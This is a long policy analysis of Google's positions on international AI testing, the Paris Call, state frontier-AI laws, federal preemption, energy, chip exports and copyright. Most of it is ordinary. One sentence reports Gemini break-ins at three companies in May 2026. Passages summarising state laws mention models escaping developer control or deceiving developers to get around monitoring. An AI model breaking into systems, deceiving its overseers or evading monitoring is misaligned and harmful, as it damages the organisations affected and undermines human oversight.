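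Countries also need a reason to join. Members could share AI or computing power only with countries that take part, or refuse to import AI from countries the organization had not certified. Ho and colleagues compare this with aviation, where countries can keep out flights from places that lack international certification. They also suggest that countries with similar views might start with a "governance club", which could make decisions faster but might find it harder to recruit other countries later. That risk also applies to the coalition Hassabis proposed at the G7, because China would have little reason to accept rules that its rivals had already written.

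### What Google asks for abroad

Google did not ask for any of these institutions in its March 2025 submission. It wanted the United States to promote "market-driven" technical standards and argue at the OECD for AI frameworks that reflect American values. It recommended existing standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organization manages its AI systems. This standard does not replace testing, because a company can follow good management procedures and still build a dangerous model.

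Google called for pressure on restrictive foreign rules. To support this, it wanted strong digital trade rules in future trade agreements and more resources for the State and Commerce Department officials who promote American digital exports. Google also used national competitiveness as an argument against regulation. Two years earlier, Ho and colleagues had warned that people were already making this argument, and that governments might regulate too little because AI brings geopolitical advantages.

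Google and the researchers want countries to have compatible rules. Ho and colleagues write that inconsistent rules can slow the spread of useful AI, and one purpose of their Governance Organization is to reduce this friction. The common risk thresholds that Google requested among "aligned countries" would serve the same purpose. But the Governance Organization could also check whether countries were undercutting one another, and Google did not ask for such checks.

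### Is recognition a step toward a shared institution?

Google's main international request is that other governments recognize the home government's tests, an approach it called "test once, run everywhere" in 2025. It hopes FARO would make this recognition automatic.

Suppose an American body tests a new model's safeguards in English and approves the model. A regulator in Brazil suspects that users can get around those safeguards more easily in Portuguese. Under automatic recognition, the model is already on sale in Brazil, and the regulator can only ask the Americans to review it again. If both countries belonged to a shared institution, Brazil could see the full results, ask for a test in Portuguese and help decide what future models must pass.

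Recognition could still lead to such an institution. Before governments accept each other's tests, their experts have to compare methods and exchange results, and may end up writing common standards. Standards set by a small group can also spread. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside the group now follow them because they consider it in their own interest.

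But the Task Force also examines whether countries have adopted good rules, and Brookings points out that countries that fall short risk being put on a financial blacklist. Brookings, whose donors include Google, wants G7 leaders to accept the AI executives' offer only if the standards are enforceable and civil society helps write them. Google's version of recognition includes neither condition. Google asks foreign governments to give up their own tests without giving them a say in the American ones.

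As Google has described it, recognition is closer to a substitute for a shared institution than a step toward one. It could also make such an institution less likely, because a company that can already sell its model everywhere has less reason to support a stricter international body, and a government that has promised not to test models has less to bargain with. Google could fix much of this by letting participating governments see the full test results and having outsiders inspect the testing body. It would also help if recognition clearly worked in both directions, with the United States accepting a French test of a French model as readily as France accepted an American test of Gemini.

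Even a fair system of recognition would deal mainly with misuse, because Google wants the tests to be narrow and focused on national security. It would not slow a race, since every country could still develop models as fast as it liked.

### The Paris Call

By autumn 2026, some governments were asking for more. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a milder agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

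The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) covers both misuse and "model misalignment, including loss of control". Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish results that aren't sensitive. They also want to share information about serious "AI control incidents". Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". FARO's attestations would not cover training or internal use. The governments also promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

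The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list from the next day added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Google was on neither list. Meta, the United States and China did not sign either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

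The Paris Call is much weaker than anything Hassabis had proposed. It creates no inspectorate and sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. A company could sign it and change very little, so the signatures are only modest evidence of commitment, and Google's absence is harder to explain.

Google does not appear to have said publicly why it didn't sign. It had earlier opposed checkpoints on development, so it may have objected to a passage in which signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize "across the model lifecycle". This is only a guess, and the passage would subject Google mainly to American standards, which were still largely voluntary. Google may also have preferred not to sign without the US government, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft depend on the same government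 and did sign.

Google did not back the Paris Call, a specific international agreement that named misuse and misalignment. Hassabis had stopped running DeepMind three months earlier, so the decision may not have been his. The missing signature doesn't show that Google opposed the agreement, and the company had made similar promises in Seoul in 2024. The Canadian government described the declaration as still open to new endorsements, so Google could join later.

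## State AI bills, trade associations and federal preemption

Google could have signed the Paris Call with little consequence. State laws are a harder test of its position because they carry fines. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed four bills on severe risks from frontier models. Google opposed the first in writing. Its position on the other three is hard to find, although it now says it has supported state laws of this kind.

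### What the four bills required

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the most demanding of the state bills. It would have applied only to models that were the most expensive or used the most computing power. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure, cause mass casualties or build CBRN weapons, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). They would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely. The final version would have required them to follow a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy of it, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

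Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law relies mostly on disclosure. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also report critical safety incidents and send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of models.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back some of what she had cut, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and she signed the bill in December on condition that they rewrite it. San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from SB 53 were about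 a 95% match for California's text. The rewrite removed a ban on releasing potentially unsafe models and cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two laws. The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which SB 1047 would have required but no state had yet enacted.

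| Duty | Bill or law | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for help with weapons and major attacks | SB 1047 | Misuse |
| Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model | SB 1047 | Misuse |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Misalignment |
| Hold back a potentially unsafe model | SB 1047, RAISE as first passed | Misuse and misalignment |
| Publish and follow a safety framework or protocol | All four | Misuse and misalignment |
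| Report catastrophic risks from internal use | SB 53 | Misalignment |
| Report safety incidents | All four | Misuse and misalignment |
| Protect whistleblowers | All four | Misuse and misalignment |
| Undergo an annual outside audit | SB 1047, SB 315 | Misuse and misalignment |

The laws go further on misalignment than either of Google's main policy papers. Illinois requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks, including mass harm from a model "escaping its developer's control", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), and the California and New York definitions are very similar. California also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

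None of the laws does much about mistakes or job losses. They help a little with race pressure, because a careless developer has the same duties as a careful one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly for this reason, arguing that without a law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" (quoted in Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*).

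Incident reporting is the weakest part of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The original RAISE Act would have required a developer to tell New York within three days if someone stole a model's weights. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, according to San Francisco Public Press. By then the warning is of little use. Gemini's break-ins at three companies in May 2026 would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents either, because nobody was hurt.

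### Google's position on each bill

| Bill | Google | Trade associations | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed it in a letter | Chamber of Progress, CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet opposed it | Meta opposed it; Anthropic offered support in return for amendments |
| SB 53 | Favored "responsible regulation" but did not endorse the bill | Chamber of Progress opposed it; CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended | Anthropic supported it |
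| RAISE Act | Lobbied, but on which side is unclear | CCIA and NetChoice asked for a veto | OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign to weaken it |
| SB 315 | No known public position | Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice opposed it; TechNet objected to the audits | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it |

Google told California legislators that SB 1047 would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". This opposition clearly fails the backing test, but how much it counts against Google depends on whether the bill was a bad one and what its opponents offered instead.

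Some of the objections were good. A coalition that included CCIA and TechNet complained in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) that the bill's "critical harms" covered automated phishing campaigns as well as weapons of mass destruction. It also argued that a developer could be liable if someone else retrained its model on weapons data. The second objection mattered most to companies such as Meta, which let anyone download their models' weights. Gemini runs on Google's own servers, so Google had less reason to fear this liability.

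Wiener's best argument was that voluntary promises depend on whoever is in charge. "We don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years," he said in 2024, as quoted by The Markup. DeepMind's leadership did change two years later, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive.

The coalition said it would instead support a California order or bill the following year that resembled the White House's voluntary commitments. SB 53 largely fit that description, since it wrote into law promises the leading labs had already made. Yet the California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to recent amendments.

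Google's own conduct on SB 53 is less clear. Maginative reported in September 2025 that Google DeepMind had not endorsed the bill, and San Francisco Public Press calls Anthropic the only major AI company to support it publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. That doesn't prove Alphabet opposed RAISE, since Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53 and eventually endorsed it.

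### Which state laws has Google supported?

In its June 2026 white paper, Google writes that it has "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks" and measures such as incident reporting, but it doesn't name the legislation. Only SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 had passed by then, though legislators in states such as Michigan and Massachusetts had introduced similar bills, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

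Google is unlikely to have supported SB 53, unless it did so privately or after the bill passed. It may have backed the amended RAISE Act in early 2026, once the act's text matched California's. It may also have supported SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already endorsed when the Illinois House passed it in late May. Google did not immediately reply to a request for comment at the time, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*.

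The claim could be true in any of these ways, but it can't count as a pass until Google names a bill and a date. The date matters because supporting a law after the governor has signed it doesn't help pass it. The terms matter too, because Google has supported several state chatbot bills while seeking exemptions for some of its products. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) also describes this pattern.

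Google could easily have removed the doubt when it published the white paper on 25 June, while SB 315 was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature. Auditors under the bill would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, and Google was proposing nearly the same audit. It could have told Pritzker that the Illinois version was sound and still reasonably preferred a federal audit.

### What the associations' letters say about Google

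A trade association represents many companies, which often disagree. Chamber of Progress lists Google as a partner, alongside Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. In recent years Google has also appeared on the member lists of CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet and ITI. Those lists don't show how much each company pays or how it votes.

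Two of the associations' letters conflict with Google's documents. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (August 2024) called mass-casualty harms from CBRN weapons "theoretical". Three months earlier, DeepMind had published a framework with a biosecurity threshold, which suggests it thought the danger was likely enough to plan for.

The second conflict concerns auditors. On 5 June 2026, CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) argued that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for the audits Illinois wanted. Twenty days later, Google wrote that well-established professional firms could perform such audits in the near term. CCIA's letter therefore can't be treated as Google's view.

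CCIA's argument has some merit, since an unqualified auditor could approve a bad safety program. A Republican leader in the Illinois Senate complained that nothing in the bill's first version would stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Legislators then clarified who could conduct audits and delayed the requirement until 2028. CCIA still wanted Illinois to study whether credible auditors existed before requiring audits, as Virginia had chosen to do. But firms have little reason to train auditors before anyone has to hire them. Google and five other developers have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

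The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected that small companies would have to spend scarce money on lawyers. This objection is weak because the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

NetChoice asked Pritzker to strike one subsection of SB 315 if he saw merit in the rest, as an alternative to a full veto (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). CCIA has opposed state AI bills more consistently. It asked governors to veto SB 1047, RAISE and SB 315, and opposed SB 53 unless amended, even though the later bills had dropped the shutdown duty and much of the liability that it objected to in 2024.

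Some of the associations' arguments match Google's. NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) said the RAISE Act would "misplace liability on developers instead of malicious actors", and CCIA (2025) objected that developers would be held responsible for uses they couldn't control. Google had made the same point to the White House three months earlier. The overlap is unsurprising because almost any developer would want less liability.

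An association's opposition can still benefit a member that stays silent, because legislators hear that the industry is against a bill without seeing the company's own name on the letter. There is no direct evidence that Google used its associations this way on frontier bills. But OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of SB 315, which showed legislators that both companies disagreed with the associations, and Google gave no such testimony.

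### Lobbying money

Google reported spending $3.35 million on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative, which compiles disclosure filings. At that rate, it would spend about $13.4 million a year. The filing covers subjects from online advertising and copyright to digital skills but doesn't divide the money among them, so it doesn't show how much Google spent on frontier AI or preemption. It also doesn't include lobbying of state legislatures.

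The $1 million fine for a first violation of the amended RAISE Act is less than a third of what Google spent on federal lobbying in three months. A fine that small would matter to Google mainly for the bad publicity.

The most visible money in the New York campaign came from Leading the Future, a political group. San Francisco Public Press reports that the group had more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The outlet does not name Google among the donors.

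### Attempts at preemption

Google asked the White House for federal preemption in March 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Republican leaders looked for another bill to attach similar language to in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

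President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it put some of the states' federal broadband money at risk. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would impose duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and outside verification. In return, states would lose some of their powers for three years.

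| Version | State rules it would remove | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, though states would face lawsuits and loss of funds | Nothing at first; officials would draft a proposal for Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Federal disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits |
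| Google's white paper, June 2026 | Not specified; the federal government would lead on national security | FARO |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, 2026 | Only duties that federal rules match or exceed | Binding federal standards and government tests |

It is unclear how much existing state law the draft would suspend. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a ban on writing and enforcing state rules on model development, which would put SB 53 on hold. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes only a ban on new rules.

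Two other Democrats joined Trahan in supporting the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". ITI praised the draft and looked forward to "preemptive federal AI legislation".

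Shaw also reports that ITI's nonprofit arm flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. The draft came out four days after they returned. The trip is good evidence that Google had access to congressional aides, but it is weak evidence that Google shaped the text. A 269-page bill takes longer than four days to write, and the aides Shaw describes worked for a House subcommittee and for members other than the two sponsors.

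### One national rule, or none

Google's best argument for federal leadership is expertise. Its white paper cites the federal government's "unique role, capabilities, and access to intelligence". A state emergency office can't judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate, because the necessary information is secret. Another argument, a democratic one, is that the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois are making rules for the whole country, although most Americans can't vote for any of their members. Lawmakers estimate that these three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety program for other states such as Ohio.

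The more common argument is that companies can't cope with a patchwork of state rules. According to Shaw, 38 states passed more than 100 AI laws in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, so the argument is convincing for AI in general. It is much weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws are so alike. Even the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the rewritten RAISE Act as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". If Congress preempted only laws on model development, it would remove the most consistent state AI laws and leave most of the patchwork in place.

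The case against preemption depends on what would replace the state laws. Google's Frontier Safety Framework and its promises in Seoul and at the White House are voluntary. The state laws let Google decide what goes in its framework but require it to follow what it publishes, and a state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. No federal law does this. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, it would have blocked these protections before most of them existed, without creating federal ones to replace them.

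A federal replacement could also be narrower than the state laws it removed. If Congress preempted SB 53 and created FARO as Google describes it, developers would still publish frameworks and would also face audits, which California doesn't require. But they would no longer have to tell a government about catastrophic risks from internal use, and their frameworks could leave out loss of control. The change might therefore improve protection against misuse but weaken it against misalignment.

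Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum that states can exceed. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a developer meeting the federal standard automatically satisfy any state rule that is no stricter. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, a company that met it would also satisfy California's 15-day deadline, but New York could keep its 72-hour limit. The company would then have two deadlines to follow, which is a small burden for a developer of this size.

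The group's five areas of risk are CBRN and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes misalignment. Google's own framework already covers all of these except explosives. Google would find other parts harder to accept, such as government examiners and the power to halt a model's development in an emergency.

### After the midterms

In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* called a federal law unlikely in the near term and concluded that the three states had in effect set a national standard. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes another moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them very unlikely. A bill that strengthened federal rules and left all state laws in place might pass Congress,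 but it would need President Trump's signature, and his administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

The most plausible compromise is some preemption of state law in exchange for federal duties stronger than those in the June draft. Google would then have to decide how strong a set of duties it would accept to get a single national rule. If it opposed a bill that preempted state law but also required tests for loss of control, it could no longer give differing state laws as its reason.

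## Energy, chip exports and copyright

Google's requests for more electricity, looser chip exports and free use of copyrighted work mainly concern what it needs to build and sell AI, whereas its position on preemption concerns rules for dangerous models. None of these requests is aimed at one of DeepMind's four risks, but companies and politicians often defend such requests by saying the United States must stay ahead of China, which is partly a claim about safety.

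### What Google wants for electricity

In March 2025, Google told the White House that a potential lack of new energy was "the core constraint to expanding AI infrastructure in the near term". It cited a projection that AI data centers would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power worldwide in 2026 than in 2024. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Two months later Porat, Kurian and colleagues (2025), in *Powering a New Era of American Innovation*, proposed 15 policies. Ruth Porat is Alphabet's president, and Kent Walker was a co-author. They describe two main delays:

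- **Environmental review.** Large projects often need an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. It takes three years on average, runs to more than 1,200 pages, and often leads to a lawsuit before construction starts.
- **Transmission lines.** A large new line can take a decade or more. The builder needs land rights and the approval of every state along the route, and the states often disagree about who benefits and who should pay.

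Porat and colleagues wanted Congress to exempt more nuclear, geothermal and carbon capture projects from full review, change how courts handle challenges, and set a standard way to divide the cost of transmission lines. They also wanted to get more capacity from the existing grid. Most states let utilities earn a fixed return on whatever they invest, so a utility makes more money from a new line than from a cheap device that increases the capacity of an old one. Google proposed letting utilities keep part of the savings from such devices, which by some estimates could free up as much as 100 gigawatts of transmission capacity.

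The shortage is real for a company that wants to connect a large site soon. Marsden Hanna, Google's head of energy and sustainability policy, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that utilities were quoting waits of five to ten years, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Ambitions Stalled by Grid Delays*. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, had earlier called energy "the most problematic thing" (Ma, 2025, *Google Cloud CEO lays out 3-part strategy to meet AI’s energy demands*).

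The size of the future shortage is much less certain. Porat and colleagues cite estimates of new US data center demand by 2030 that range from 15 to 90 gigawatts. Efficiency gains could also limit the growth in energy demand, as they did between 2010 and 2018, when the world's data centers did 550% more computing work with only 6% more energy. But Google's efficiency gains have not kept up with its computing growth recently, and its electricity use rose 27% in 2024.

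In its June 2026 white paper, Google asked for an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the grid, a public-private effort to build power plants and transmission lines much faster. Drivers paid for most of the interstate highways through fuel taxes, so a grid program funded the same way would charge the heaviest new users of electricity, including Google.

### From rivalry with China to household bills

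Google's case for more electricity did shift from China toward affordability, but the first argument never went away.

In February 2025, Caroline Golin, Google's global head of energy market development, described a "power capacity crisis" in the AI race with China, according to Newsio's *Google says U.S. is facing a power capacity crisis* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and efficient model, and shares in power companies had fallen because investors thought AI might need less electricity than expected. In its March submission, Google was less direct and didn't mention China in the passage on energy. In May, Porat and colleagues based their argument mainly on economic growth.

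Three Democratic senators wrote to Google about its data centers and household bills. In its January 2026 reply, Google (2026) said data centers could be "a critical part of the solution to energy affordability". It promised that Google, not local residents, would pay for any new grid infrastructure its growth required.

Hanna used both arguments on the same day in February. He told the House subcommittee that "winning the AI race requires winning the energy race" and that China had an advantage because it built energy infrastructure quickly. He also said "At Google we pay our way", according to Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs* (2026). Four months later, in the energy chapter of the white paper, Google wrote about household rates and communities but did not mention the AI race.

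The difference in audience explains much of the change in Google's argument. The senators had asked about bills, and Brian Babin, the chairman of the full House committee, was worried about China. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* contrasted American permitting delays with China's "state-directed model", which builds data centers and power supply together. Public anger about data centers also grew before the midterm elections. Google's requests stayed much the same throughout, so the change in argument reflects politics more than Google's reasons for wanting the electricity.

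### Do data centers raise household bills?

Much of the cost of electricity is fixed, because a utility has to pay for its lines and power stations however much it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center would then need another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The table shows what could happen to the fixed cost in a household's bill.

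| Situation | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| No data center | 10 cents |
| The existing grid can supply the data center | 8 cents |
| The utility spends another $400 million a year, and all customers share it | 11.2 cents |
| The utility spends the same amount, and the data center pays all of it | 8 cents |
| The utility spends the same amount, and the data center never opens | 14 cents |

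Google's argument is about the second and fourth rows, while its critics fear the outcomes in the third and fifth. Both could be right about different places. Google designed its Capacity Commitment Framework to prevent the outcome in the fifth row. Under the framework, a large customer signs a binding contract before the utility builds anything, so that other customers don't have to pay if the large customer's plans change. Several utilities had adopted the framework by November 2025.

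Google wrote in the white paper that "data center growth can actually reduce electricity rates", and linked to a study by the consultancy E3. *Are Data Centers Driving Up Electricity Rates?* (2026) is more cautious than Google's claim, and its summary calls the relationship between growing demand and rising rates "unclear". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group that includes Google, paid for the study, although E3 says it wrote it independently.

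E3 reviewed 11 recent studies, which showed that states where electricity demand grew most, such as Texas and Virginia, had the smallest rate increases. California and New York used less electricity and had the largest increases. The studies also showed no evidence that households had subsidized data centers in the past. But a comparison of states can't establish the cause, because data centers may choose states where power is already cheap, and high prices may drive heavy users away.

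Demand growth has had a worse effect on prices in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and a dozen other states. Power companies there bid in auctions to supply capacity for times of peak demand. E3 attributed about half of the price increase between two recent auctions to growing demand. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also finds that demand growth has coincided with lower prices nationally, but proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM.

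Other studies disagree about whether data centers raised or lowered electricity rates, but agree that past effects were small. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, found that data centers modestly lowered average rates between 2015 and 2024, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026). The full study, E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in a group of counties after their first data center arrived.

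Most of this evidence comes from a period when the grid still had spare capacity, as in the second row of the table, so we can't infer much from it about a boom that requires new power stations. Google's letter to the senators has this weakness because it cites Virginia as a place where prices fell after 2019. Virginia's customers have since faced PJM's higher capacity prices.

It is also hard to check whether Google covers its own costs. Google told the senators that most terms of its contracts with utilities are confidential, though regulators can review the prices. At the February hearing, Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that no other major US sector growing so quickly had "as many public data blind spots". Very few operators disclose the energy and water use of individual data centers. Google could make its promise more believable by asking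 for a law requiring every operator to disclose these figures, but the white paper contains no such request.

### The permitting law of December 2026

President Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge on the day Hanna testified, and said that major technology companies would have an obligation to provide for their own power needs. Google signed the pledge and supports putting it into federal law, which means accepting a legal duty that would cost it money. Google's position on the pledge is clearer than anything it has written about which of FARO's rules would be compulsory.

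Congress then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The House approved it 249 to 176 on 1 December 2026 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), and Trump signed it two days later. The Act speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and power plants of every kind. It narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to cancel a permit. It is also meant to make data center developers pay for their own power.

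The Act closely matches what Google requested in June, when it supported "comprehensive federal permitting reform", including new transmission lines and more certainty about permits. Google deserves little of the credit, because many others wanted the same thing, including renewable energy companies, oil and gas companies and labor unions.

Most environmental groups opposed the Act. Faster permits will help build the transmission lines that solar and wind farms need, but they will also help gas pipelines and gas-fired power plants, which many data center companies prefer. Some Democrats objected to the Act's effects on environmental law and on state and tribal authority, while others thought no better deal was possible under a Republican president (DiGangi, 2026, *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*). The law could speed up data center projects in Utah and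 make them harder for residents to fight, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill* (2026).

A stronger grid is only slightly connected to DeepMind's four risks. More spare capacity would make blackouts less likely, whether a mistake, a saboteur or a misaligned agent disrupted the grid. But data centers will use much of the new capacity, so that part won't be spare.

### The diffusion rule

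The US government restricts exports of the specialized chips that AI developers need. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, published a rule called *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
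|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Poland and Brazil | A quota of about 50,000 chips per country through 2027, plus more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Effectively none |

Large cloud companies such as Google rent out computing power from data centers around the world. A company based in a tier 1 country could apply for a general approval to build data centers in tier 2 countries without using up those countries' quotas. It had to meet strict security standards, keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in tier 1 countries, and put no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

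An American cloud company with a million advanced chips would have to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 in tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in a tier 2 country such as India. To build a larger data center in India, it would first have to expand elsewhere.

Google told the White House that such rules imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and might undermine the administration's economic goals. It said it supported the national security aims and would send a more detailed analysis by the 15 May deadline. It also asked for faster export licensing and AI tools to help the export agency catch smugglers.

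The rule was a real burden, but it also gave the largest American companies an advantage that Google didn't mention in its submission. In the example, one approved company could send 70,000 chips to India, more than the ordinary quota for the whole country. A local competitor had to share that quota or seek a narrower approval with its own limit.

Google's commercial interest is unusually complicated because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and also buys chips from Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reported that Kurian described Nvidia as a partner and said Google was the only company to offer every layer of AI, from energy and chips to models and applications. Google mostly rents out its TPUs through its cloud, so limits on overseas data centers restrict where it can sell computing power from its own chips as well as from Nvidia's. Anthropic, which sells models but no chips, supported the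 diffusion rule and asked officials to tighten parts of it. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs.

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying and comments were due. After that, even a very good analysis from Google could have changed little. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with countries in the second tier. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had also objected, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of Google's influence.

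The rule was more closely related to the risks DeepMind describes than anything in Google's energy requests. It required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, and its security standards would have made those weights harder to steal from overseas data centers. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says its recommended security levels work only if the whole field applies them, and the rule would have held Google's largest competitors to strict security abroad. Google could have asked the government to drop the quotas and keep the security standards, but in its submission it discussed only the burden on cloud companies.

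### Fair use and data mining

Google also wants to train its models on publicly available text, images and video without asking the owners. In the United States this depends on *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some copying of protected work without permission. Courts consider four factors:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new.
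2. The nature of the original work. Fiction usually gets more protection than facts.
3. How much of the work was copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work.

Many other countries have specific copyright exceptions for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The European Union allows it for commercial purposes unless the owner opts out in a machine-readable form. Britain allows it only for non-commercial research.

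Google told the White House in 2025 that such exceptions let companies train AI "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and avoid long and unpredictable negotiations. It gave scientific papers as an example. A researcher may want an AI system to search millions of them for a new hypothesis, which would be impractical if it required a separate deal with every publisher. The argument is good for scientific research, but it doesn't apply nearly as well to a commercial image generator, whose users may otherwise have hired an illustrator.

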